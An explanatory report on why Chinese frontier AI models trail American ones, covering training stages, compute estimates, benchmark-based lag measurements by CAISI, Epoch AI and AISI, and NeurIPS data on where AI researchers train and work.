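# AI talent and research capacity in the United States and China, and what explains the gap in training large models

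## What it takes to train a large model, and the three explanations for the gap

American and Chinese companies train almost all of the world's frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached anywhere when they come out. The strongest are American, and the best Chinese models follow some months behind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese labs, estimates the lab's own lag on reasoning tests at roughly three to six months. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* calls the contest over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". It also reports that 41% of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, now work in China and 34% in the United States, so China ought to be ahead if the number of researchers alone decided the contest.

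The gap has three main possible explanations. American labs may have more computing power, be better at science, or have had more practice at running very large training jobs. Making a model involves several stages, and each draws on computing power, science and practice in different proportions.

### The stages of making a model

A lab starts by collecting text and code, removing what is repetitive or worthless, and cutting the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For V4, DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion tokens. Its engineers filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk, because training on too much of that material can make a model worse, and they gave particular attention to long documents such as scientific papers. American labs also draw on private collections like search results and social media feeds, as Luong writes in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper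 for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. They buy labelled data from outside firms and put considerable engineering effort into turning microfilm and physical archives into usable text. All this takes a great deal of labour and a feel for which data will help, but few chips compared with the later stages.

Nobody can be sure of that in advance, so labs run trials. A researcher who has an idea for a better data mix or network design trains small models with and without the change, then extrapolates the results to the full size. This is possible because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that performance improves predictably as a model gets more parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), more data and more compute (computing power). Lockwood, in a technical note on scaling laws, notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance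 from experiments that used 0.1% of the compute of the full run.

Each experiment may be small, but labs run very many of them. Experiments use most of an AI lab's compute, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even at fairly poor labs such as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Research scientists matter most in this work. A shortage of chips also harms it in a way that outsiders rarely see. Some ideas bring larger gains the more compute a lab applies, so a lab that can run only small experiments may discard a good idea.

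Pre-training comes next and is usually the longest step. The model goes through all the data, learning to predict each next token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so it adjusted the model's parameters at least about 350,000 times. Thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. Luong notes that some will fail, so engineers must build in enough redundancy to keep a local fault from ruining a run that costs millions of dollars.

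Training can also become unstable. Engineers watch the loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts, and sometimes it rises sharply without warning. This happened repeatedly while DeepSeek was training V4. Restarting from an earlier saved copy let the run continue, but the spikes returned. The engineers traced them to extreme values in one part of the network and found two remedies. One caps the values. The other uses a slightly older copy of the parameters to decide which part of the network handles each token, and it switches on automatically when a spike begins. Both worked, though why they work "remains an open question". A year earlier, Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, had solved a different kind of instability. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch) that the lab used to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without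 a spike. Engineers at this stage therefore use some published science and a good deal of skill in noticing trouble early and trying fixes.

A pre-trained model can do little besides continue a text fluently. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or an agent that can carry out tasks. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek then trained a single final model to match the specialists' outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and in this case all the models came from the same lab. Agents also need an environment in which to attempt tasks during training, so DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated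 computers at once.

Small decisions can spoil this stage. Urgent jobs and hardware failures can interrupt any task on DeepSeek's cluster, so its system records every token and resumes unfinished answers where they stopped. Restarting them from the beginning would gradually train the model to be brief, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models separate from Moonshot's Kimi K2, reports a different problem. When the developers applied their recipe for reinforcement learning on mathematics to the smallest model, its outputs lost their variety, which left few different attempts to learn from. They overcame this by alternating between mathematics and coding.

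Throughout this work, a lab has to evaluate its models to know whether a change helped. To rate V4 at programming, DeepSeek took 114 problems from 14 online contests, generated 32 solutions to each, and checked them against tests that experts had written. It also built private tests based on what its customers ask for, because it believed standard benchmarks often miss this. Good evaluation depends on people who know the subject and can think of ways a score might mislead.

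The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for users. Serving more customers takes more chips, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time, so more efficient serving can free compute for research. With a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing information about earlier tokens. Such savings require both new network designs and systems engineering.

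### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and a rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting a token again each time the model sees it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of 6. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 more.

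Most of the large Chinese models need one adjustment. They are mixtures of experts: the network contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion are active for any given token, and the active number is the one to use:

C = 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total by mistake gives 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too much. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the common 16-bit format, and large runs typically achieve 30–50% of the theoretical maximum, according to Epoch AI. At 40%, ten thousand such chips would do the correct number of operations in four weeks.

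The same calculation for Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the American side, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times V4-Pro's training compute, was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI. It came out in February 2025, more than a year before V4.

The formula omits post-training, experiment compute (the chip time used for trials and research), and the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. It also omits compute efficiency, the capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute. Training compute multiplied by compute efficiency gives effective compute. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, released by Moonshot in July 2026, has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. If the figure is right,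 10²⁴ operations with K3's recipe are worth 2.5 × 10²⁴ with K2's.

### The main labs and what they publish

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models or comes within about a year of them. Twelve matter most here.

| Lab | Main models | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT | Flagships closed; weights of some smaller models |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | Closed |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini closed; weights of the smaller Gemma models |
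| Meta (US) | Llama | Llama weights, with licence restrictions |
| xAI (US) | Grok | Recent flagships closed; weights of some older models |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V and R series | Weights and detailed technical reports |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Weights and reports for most models; some flagships closed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi | Weights and technical reports |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM | Weights and technical reports |
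| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax M series | Weights; reports for some models |
| ByteDance Seed (China) | Seed, Doubao | Flagships closed; weights of some smaller models; research papers |
| Tencent (China) | Hunyuan | Weights of some models |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. "Open source" properly covers the code and training data too, though companies and newspapers often use the phrase for open-weight models. Luong observes that most models described as open offer only the weights. Outsiders can use and adapt a model with only its weights, but they learn little about how to train one. Technical reports provide some of that information. Moonshot shared more than most developers do with Kimi K3. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company released the model's weights,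 a report and key parts of the software used to train it.

These policies change. By its own count, Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, but in July the company promised to release the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward. By spring 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

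The big American labs have a commercial reason for secrecy. Luong argues that their advantage rests partly on training know-how, infrastructure and the composition of their data, which a firm can protect only as trade secrets. Because Chinese labs publish a large part of their best work while American labs hold most of theirs back, a count of published techniques will probably make the American labs look weaker than they are.

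### Three explanations

One explanation is that American labs lead because they have more chips, which let them run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute explains the gap, a Chinese lab with its current staff and an American lab's chips would soon catch up.

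Scientific capability is the ability to find, understand and prove new methods. Evidence of it includes papers and original techniques, such as Moonshot's optimizer. If this is what Chinese labs lack, they would use extra chips largely to run inferior designs at greater expense.

Practical know-how is skill in making large training runs work. People gain it by working on such runs, and they write down only part of it. Someone may understand every equation in the V4 report and still not recognise the early signs of a loss spike, or may restart interrupted answers from scratch and not know, months later, why the model's answers have become short.

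A hypothetical case shows how the three explanations differ. Suppose a leading lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and three rivals each produce a model only as good as the leader could have made with 10²⁵. The chip-poor rival used the leader's methods and made no mistakes, but had only enough chips for a tenth of the operations. The outdated rival used the full 10²⁶ FLOP on an older design that gets a tenth as much out of each operation. The inexperienced rival had the chips and had read all the papers, but its engineers wasted nine tenths of the computation on badly configured runs and trained the released model with the rest.

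A customer who tested the three models could not tell which lab lacked chips, which had outdated ideas and which lacked experience, because all three fall short by the same factor of ten in effective compute. The labs need different remedies. The first needs more hardware, the second might catch up with a single good paper, and the third needs more attempts at training or people who have made such attempts elsewhere. A lab's hiring does not identify the cause either. KrASIA reported in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu became chief AI scientist at Tencent. The move may have brought Tencent scientific ideas, experience of how a frontier lab works, or both.

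Real labs are harder to sort than invented ones because the three causes affect one another. Testing a new method at scale takes chips, so a shortage of compute one year can look like a shortage of discoveries the next. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came from OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute. Know-how depends even more directly on chips, since engineers can hardly learn to run a ten-thousand-chip job at a company that has two thousand. Know-how and discoveries also affect compute, because a lab that wastes fewer runs or finds a more efficient design in effect gains more of it. Luong attributes part of the recent series of efficient Chinese designs to scarcity, as labs that could not buy more chips looked for ways to need fewer.

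## How far Chinese models trail American ones

A capability lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model that matches its capability. Release dates are easy to find, but deciding whether two models match is much harder, because one may be just as good as the other at mathematics and far worse at breaking into a computer network. Testers have to combine many scores into one number to measure the lag, and the result depends heavily on which scores they choose. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one set of tests gives a lag of about two months and another gives about eight.

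### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, has published a clear explanation of how to calculate a lag between models. It uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams, and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions.

Every model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

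p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time, and its chance of success rises towards 1 as θ grows. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so a model with a higher θ than another has better odds by the same factor on every task.

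CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it takes a large table of models' results on each task and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. This method can compare two models even if they have not taken all the same tests. For its evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which it reports for V4-Pro. It gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would not outweigh one with thirty.

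The last step brings in time. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the analysts plot ability against release date and keep only models that beat every earlier one from the same country, beginning with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They then fit a straight line to each country's points. If the American line is θ = a + b × t, and a Chinese model with ability θ₁ comes out at time t₁, then

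lag = t₁ − (θ₁ − a) / b

On the chart, the lag in months is the horizontal distance from the Chinese model back to the American line. It equals the vertical gap divided by the slope b, so it depends on how fast the American frontier is moving as well as on the size of the gap.

### CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4-Pro

On CAISI's ability scale, V4-Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. These figures imply that the American frontier had been rising by nearly 60 points a month. The margin of error on V4-Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks at that rate, but it doesn't cover how the result might change with different tests.

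The points convert into odds. According to CAISI, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so the gap of 460 points gives

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

CAISI's later report equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which makes the ratio about 14, a difference due only to rounding. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If V4-Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60% of the time. But if V4-Pro already solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach only 99.6%, and few tests are precise enough to show that improvement.

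The individual scores follow this pattern.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
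| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4-Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests but lost heavily on hacking, rewriting programs and abstract reasoning, and finished about 200 points behind. Even on hacking, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times V4-Pro's. Averaging across tasks shrinks the difference, because every benchmark contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail.

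DeepSeek's technical report is much more flattering. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. A developer has a reason to pick tests on which its model does well. It may also have steered training towards them without meaning to deceive, because labs use public benchmarks to judge their own progress.

The pattern was already visible in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest and came within a point of it on a broad test of knowledge. But it solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

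### Objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open models, trace the large gap to just three tests. CAISI ran the hacking test on only a subset of tasks for V4-Pro and estimated the rest, it keeps PortBench private, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's weighting strengthens this objection because the three tests carry about half the total weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth and V4-Pro took one test in each, while PortBench is half of software engineering.

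The small gaps between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 on the other six tests may partly reflect how high both models scored. Both got at least 90% on four of them, where even a large difference in ability would barely show. Epoch AI describes how benchmarks close to their maximum made GPT-5.5 look about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, until newer, harder ones revealed a big gap. But scores on the other two tests, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, had plenty of room to rise, and GPT-5.5 still led by only five to seven percentage points. Both tests are public, so models may have seen similar material in training, but no one has shown that this helped V4-Pro more than its rivals.

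CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make a Chinese model look bad. It has since repeated the comparison with a different selection of tests for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. This time it left out ARC-AGI-2 and did not have to estimate the hacking score, which removed the most doubtful parts of the earlier comparison. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The gap is therefore somewhat smaller without those parts, but it remains.

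Brand and Lambert also complain that CAISI runs every model in the same simple set-up, with basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens. Programmers use richer software such as Claude Code, which labs train their models to work in, and testing the models that way might well change the results. CAISI itself found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. But better software would presumably help American models too, and it's unclear which side would gain more. Brand thinks the open models are close behind, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

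### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking was four months behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 145.3 in July 2025 compared with Gemini's 144.0 in March. But Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored about 145 later that year, still below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April.

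Such small differences are weak evidence. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so one point equals a little under a month of progress. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to almost a year of progress. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the range equals about three and a half months. The estimated lag for a single model can easily be wrong by about three months, so the seven-month average is more trustworthy than either extreme.

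Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index and found a shorter lag of four months for the first months of 2026. They compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so their result is relevant here, but they count closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max with the American closed models. They also found an average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right because the top score rises in jumps. A new model may match an American one from four months earlier just after another American lab has released a model that scores well above both.

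Tests in a single field can give a different answer again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI looks for the earlier closed model with the most similar results rather than fitting a trend line. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older.

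The institute also runs longer tests, in which a model must attack a simulated company network by itself. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not led the field. AISI treats these runs as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Still, the longer lag on longer tasks agrees with CAISI's finding that Chinese models fall further behind on tasks with many steps than on exam questions.

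The gap looks smallest in user votes. On the website Arena, people choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer, and the site turns their votes into ratings. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* reported a narrow gap between American and Chinese models on such rankings. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena for building web pages. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

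These results are consistent. Any leading model can handle most people's requests, so voters choose on style, layout and speed. Their votes are useful to someone choosing a product, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a lab's best model does the most difficult work, which matters more for judging who is better at training models.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shocked the United States. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking at 40% lower cost. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the accepted view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Analysts thought it could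 narrow the gap to "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in government tests of its cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the American leaders reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

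The two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the labs can build, not what customers can buy. They also calculated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. K3 may be unusually weak at hacking if, as The Decoder suggests, Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, since filters block advanced attacks in those answers. Hacking scores are therefore a poor guide to K3's general level. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi considered all the results and judged K3 to be at least four months behind, with six as the best guess. That seems more plausible than a few weeks, given the FrontierMath score.

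K3.1 Pro followed in October. It has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combined measure, it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only the month before (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, which supports the developer's figure in this case.

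This position changed within weeks. At the launch, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cited Artificial Analysis's judgement that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December it was again 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The gap had widened because American labs had released better models. Measuring the gap in months is a good idea because a model's lag behind a particular predecessor stays fixed, while the gap in points changes with every launch.

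EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days, or about three months, to reach the level of an American predecessor on a new measure, the Progress Index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks and concluded that the gap in hacking had "broadly held". The lag in that comparison was four months.

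K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Moonshot had also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights, so the lab's own skill may be greater than these results indicate.

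The newest Chinese models probably trail American ones by about three to six months. That is less than CAISI's eight-month figure for V4-Pro, but the evidence for the shorter lag comes mainly from one company. The two months before K3.1 Pro were so quiet that people in China had begun to ask whether the country's labs were falling behind again.

### What a lag in months hides

All these estimates use release dates, and labs finish models before they release them. Suppose an American lab holds a model back for h₁ months and a Chinese lab holds its matching model for h₂ months. The time between the two labs reaching that level is then

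true lag = measured lag + h₁ − h₂

If the American lab waits four months to release a model and the Chinese lab waits one, a measured lag of six months means a real lag of nine. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited. CAISI's chart for V4-Pro included only publicly available models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 but held back from general release. CAISI later measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5. Its lead over GPT-5.5 varied by test, however. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2.

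A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much models improve in a month. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. At the newer pace, the score rises about as much in seven months as it did in 13 months at the older one. So if the lag shrinks from 13 months to seven, the difference in ability may be just as large as before, and if the lag stays the same while progress speeds up, Chinese models are falling further behind in ability.

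METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. If Chinese models follow the same path seven months later, the factor between them and the leaders is

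2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.85

When the best American model can handle 20-hour tasks, its Chinese counterpart can handle tasks of a little over five hours. Even with a four-month lag, the American model could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. These figures assume that one doubling time fits every kind of work, which is doubtful. For hacking, AISI estimated in February 2026 that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag means the American model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make the ratio only 1.8 for the same lag.

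## How many leading AI researchers each country trains and employs

The available counts of researchers make it hard to believe that Chinese labs trail by several months because they lack good researchers. The most useful counts come from a series of studies of authors at NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025, carried out the first two, on the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, continued the series in September 2026 with the study that placed 41% of authors in China and 34% in the United States.

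### How the study assigns people to countries

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers for its 2025 conference, with 25,677 authors. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) puts the sample at 10,280 authors, or 40% of the total. Their career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools helped process the histories and that people checked the results. MacroPolo's staff had worked more slowly, looking authors up on LinkedIn and personal websites, which limited them to 867 authors in 2022 and 675 in 2019 (*Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*).

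An author's origin is the country of their first degree, so anyone who took a first degree at a university in China counts as a Chinese-origin researcher, whatever their nationality. Their workplace is the country of their current employer or university, and graduate students are included. For example, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, and worked at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where he helped invent residual networks, a design now found in almost all generative AI models. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, so he would count as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States.

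The table gives the results of all three editions. Two columns cover 2022 because the new study revised the older figures.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022, original | 2022, revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 18% | – | 13% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
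| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | – | 57% | 69% |
| American-origin researchers who work in the US | about 90% | – | – | 89% |

The last two rows are retention rates, the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work there. China's has doubled since 2019, when MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 56% of Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States. It has also passed Europe's rate of 60%, though South Korea's is higher, at 77%. The Carnegie Endowment study suggests that graduates now find jobs more easily in China's AI industry and that American visa rules make it harder for them to leave.

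These figures allow a rough calculation of why China overtook the United States. The share of all authors who both took their first degree in China and work there is

2022: 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26%

2025: 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 39%

The result for 2025 would have been about 32% if either China's share of first degrees or its retention had risen alone. Growth in training and retention therefore mattered about equally.

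The 39% is close to the 41% of all authors who work in China, so roughly 97% of the authors working there took their first degree in the country. In the United States, the share who both took their first degree there and work there is 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 12%, out of the 34% who work there, so about two thirds of the authors working there have a foreign first degree. China has built its research workforce almost entirely from its own universities. They awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

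The American share has fallen, but the number of researchers working in the United States has probably grown. MacroPolo's sample had 4.7 authors per paper in 2022, when NeurIPS accepted about 2,700 papers, so there were perhaps 12,500 authors in all. On that basis, the number working in the United States rose from about 5,800 in 2022 to 8,800 three years later, while the number in China rose from about 3,400 to 10,400.

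### How firm the figures are

The sample has more than 10,000 authors, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain China's lead in it. But Ma and Yang could include only authors with full career histories, and the 60% they left out may differ. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact shares, which put China ahead by 6.4 percentage points in the sample. If the United States leads by more than 4.3 points among the authors left out, it leads among all NeurIPS authors.

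The Economist analysed the same conference separately and got somewhat lower figures for China. It found that 51% of authors had started out there, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives 37% as the share now based there. The Economist also put China's retention at nearly 70%, close to Ma and Yang's figure. The order of the two countries is therefore less certain than the headlines suggest, but these differences are much too small to explain China's rise since 2019.

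Two Carnegie publications give different figures for 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) put 42% of that year's authors at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Ma and Yang's study, published nine months later, gave 46% and 27%. The older figures are MacroPolo's own, and MIT Technology Review (2024) reported the same 28% for China. Ma and Yang presumably recalculated them, since they also give a retention rate for 2022, which Sheehan and Zhuang say MacroPolo's original edition lacked.

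It's unclear why the numbers changed, but the two versions may use different measures of location. MacroPolo recorded both the country where each author worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters. A researcher in Tencent's American office is in the United States on the first measure and in China on the second. In the 2019 sample, 34% of Chinese-origin researchers were physically in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang count 37% at Chinese institutions, so switching measures could move a figure by a few points. The change matters little because the United States led by at least 14 points in both versions, and MacroPolo put the margin of error for 2022 at 7 points.

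### What "30 to 1" means

The Carnegie Endowment study describes a 30-to-1 balance of "talent flows" in America's favour, with a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. This wording makes the figures sound like a count of people who crossed the Pacific that year. The summary of *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story published by The Straits Times, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, only one in China "made the opposite journey".

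The figures actually compare where people took their first degrees with where they work now:

balance = (Chinese-origin researchers in the US) / (American-origin researchers in China)

net gain = (researchers working in a country) − (researchers with a first degree from that country)

The published percentages are enough to check the second formula. In the sample of 10,280 people, about 3,516 worked in the United States and 1,336 had an American first degree, a difference of +2,180. For China the numbers are 4,174 and 5,860, a difference of −1,686. Both differences match the published ones to within rounding, since one percentage point of the sample is 103 people. The formula ignores when people moved, so someone who moved to the United States in 2005 adds as much to the "gain" for 2025 as someone who arrived in 2025.

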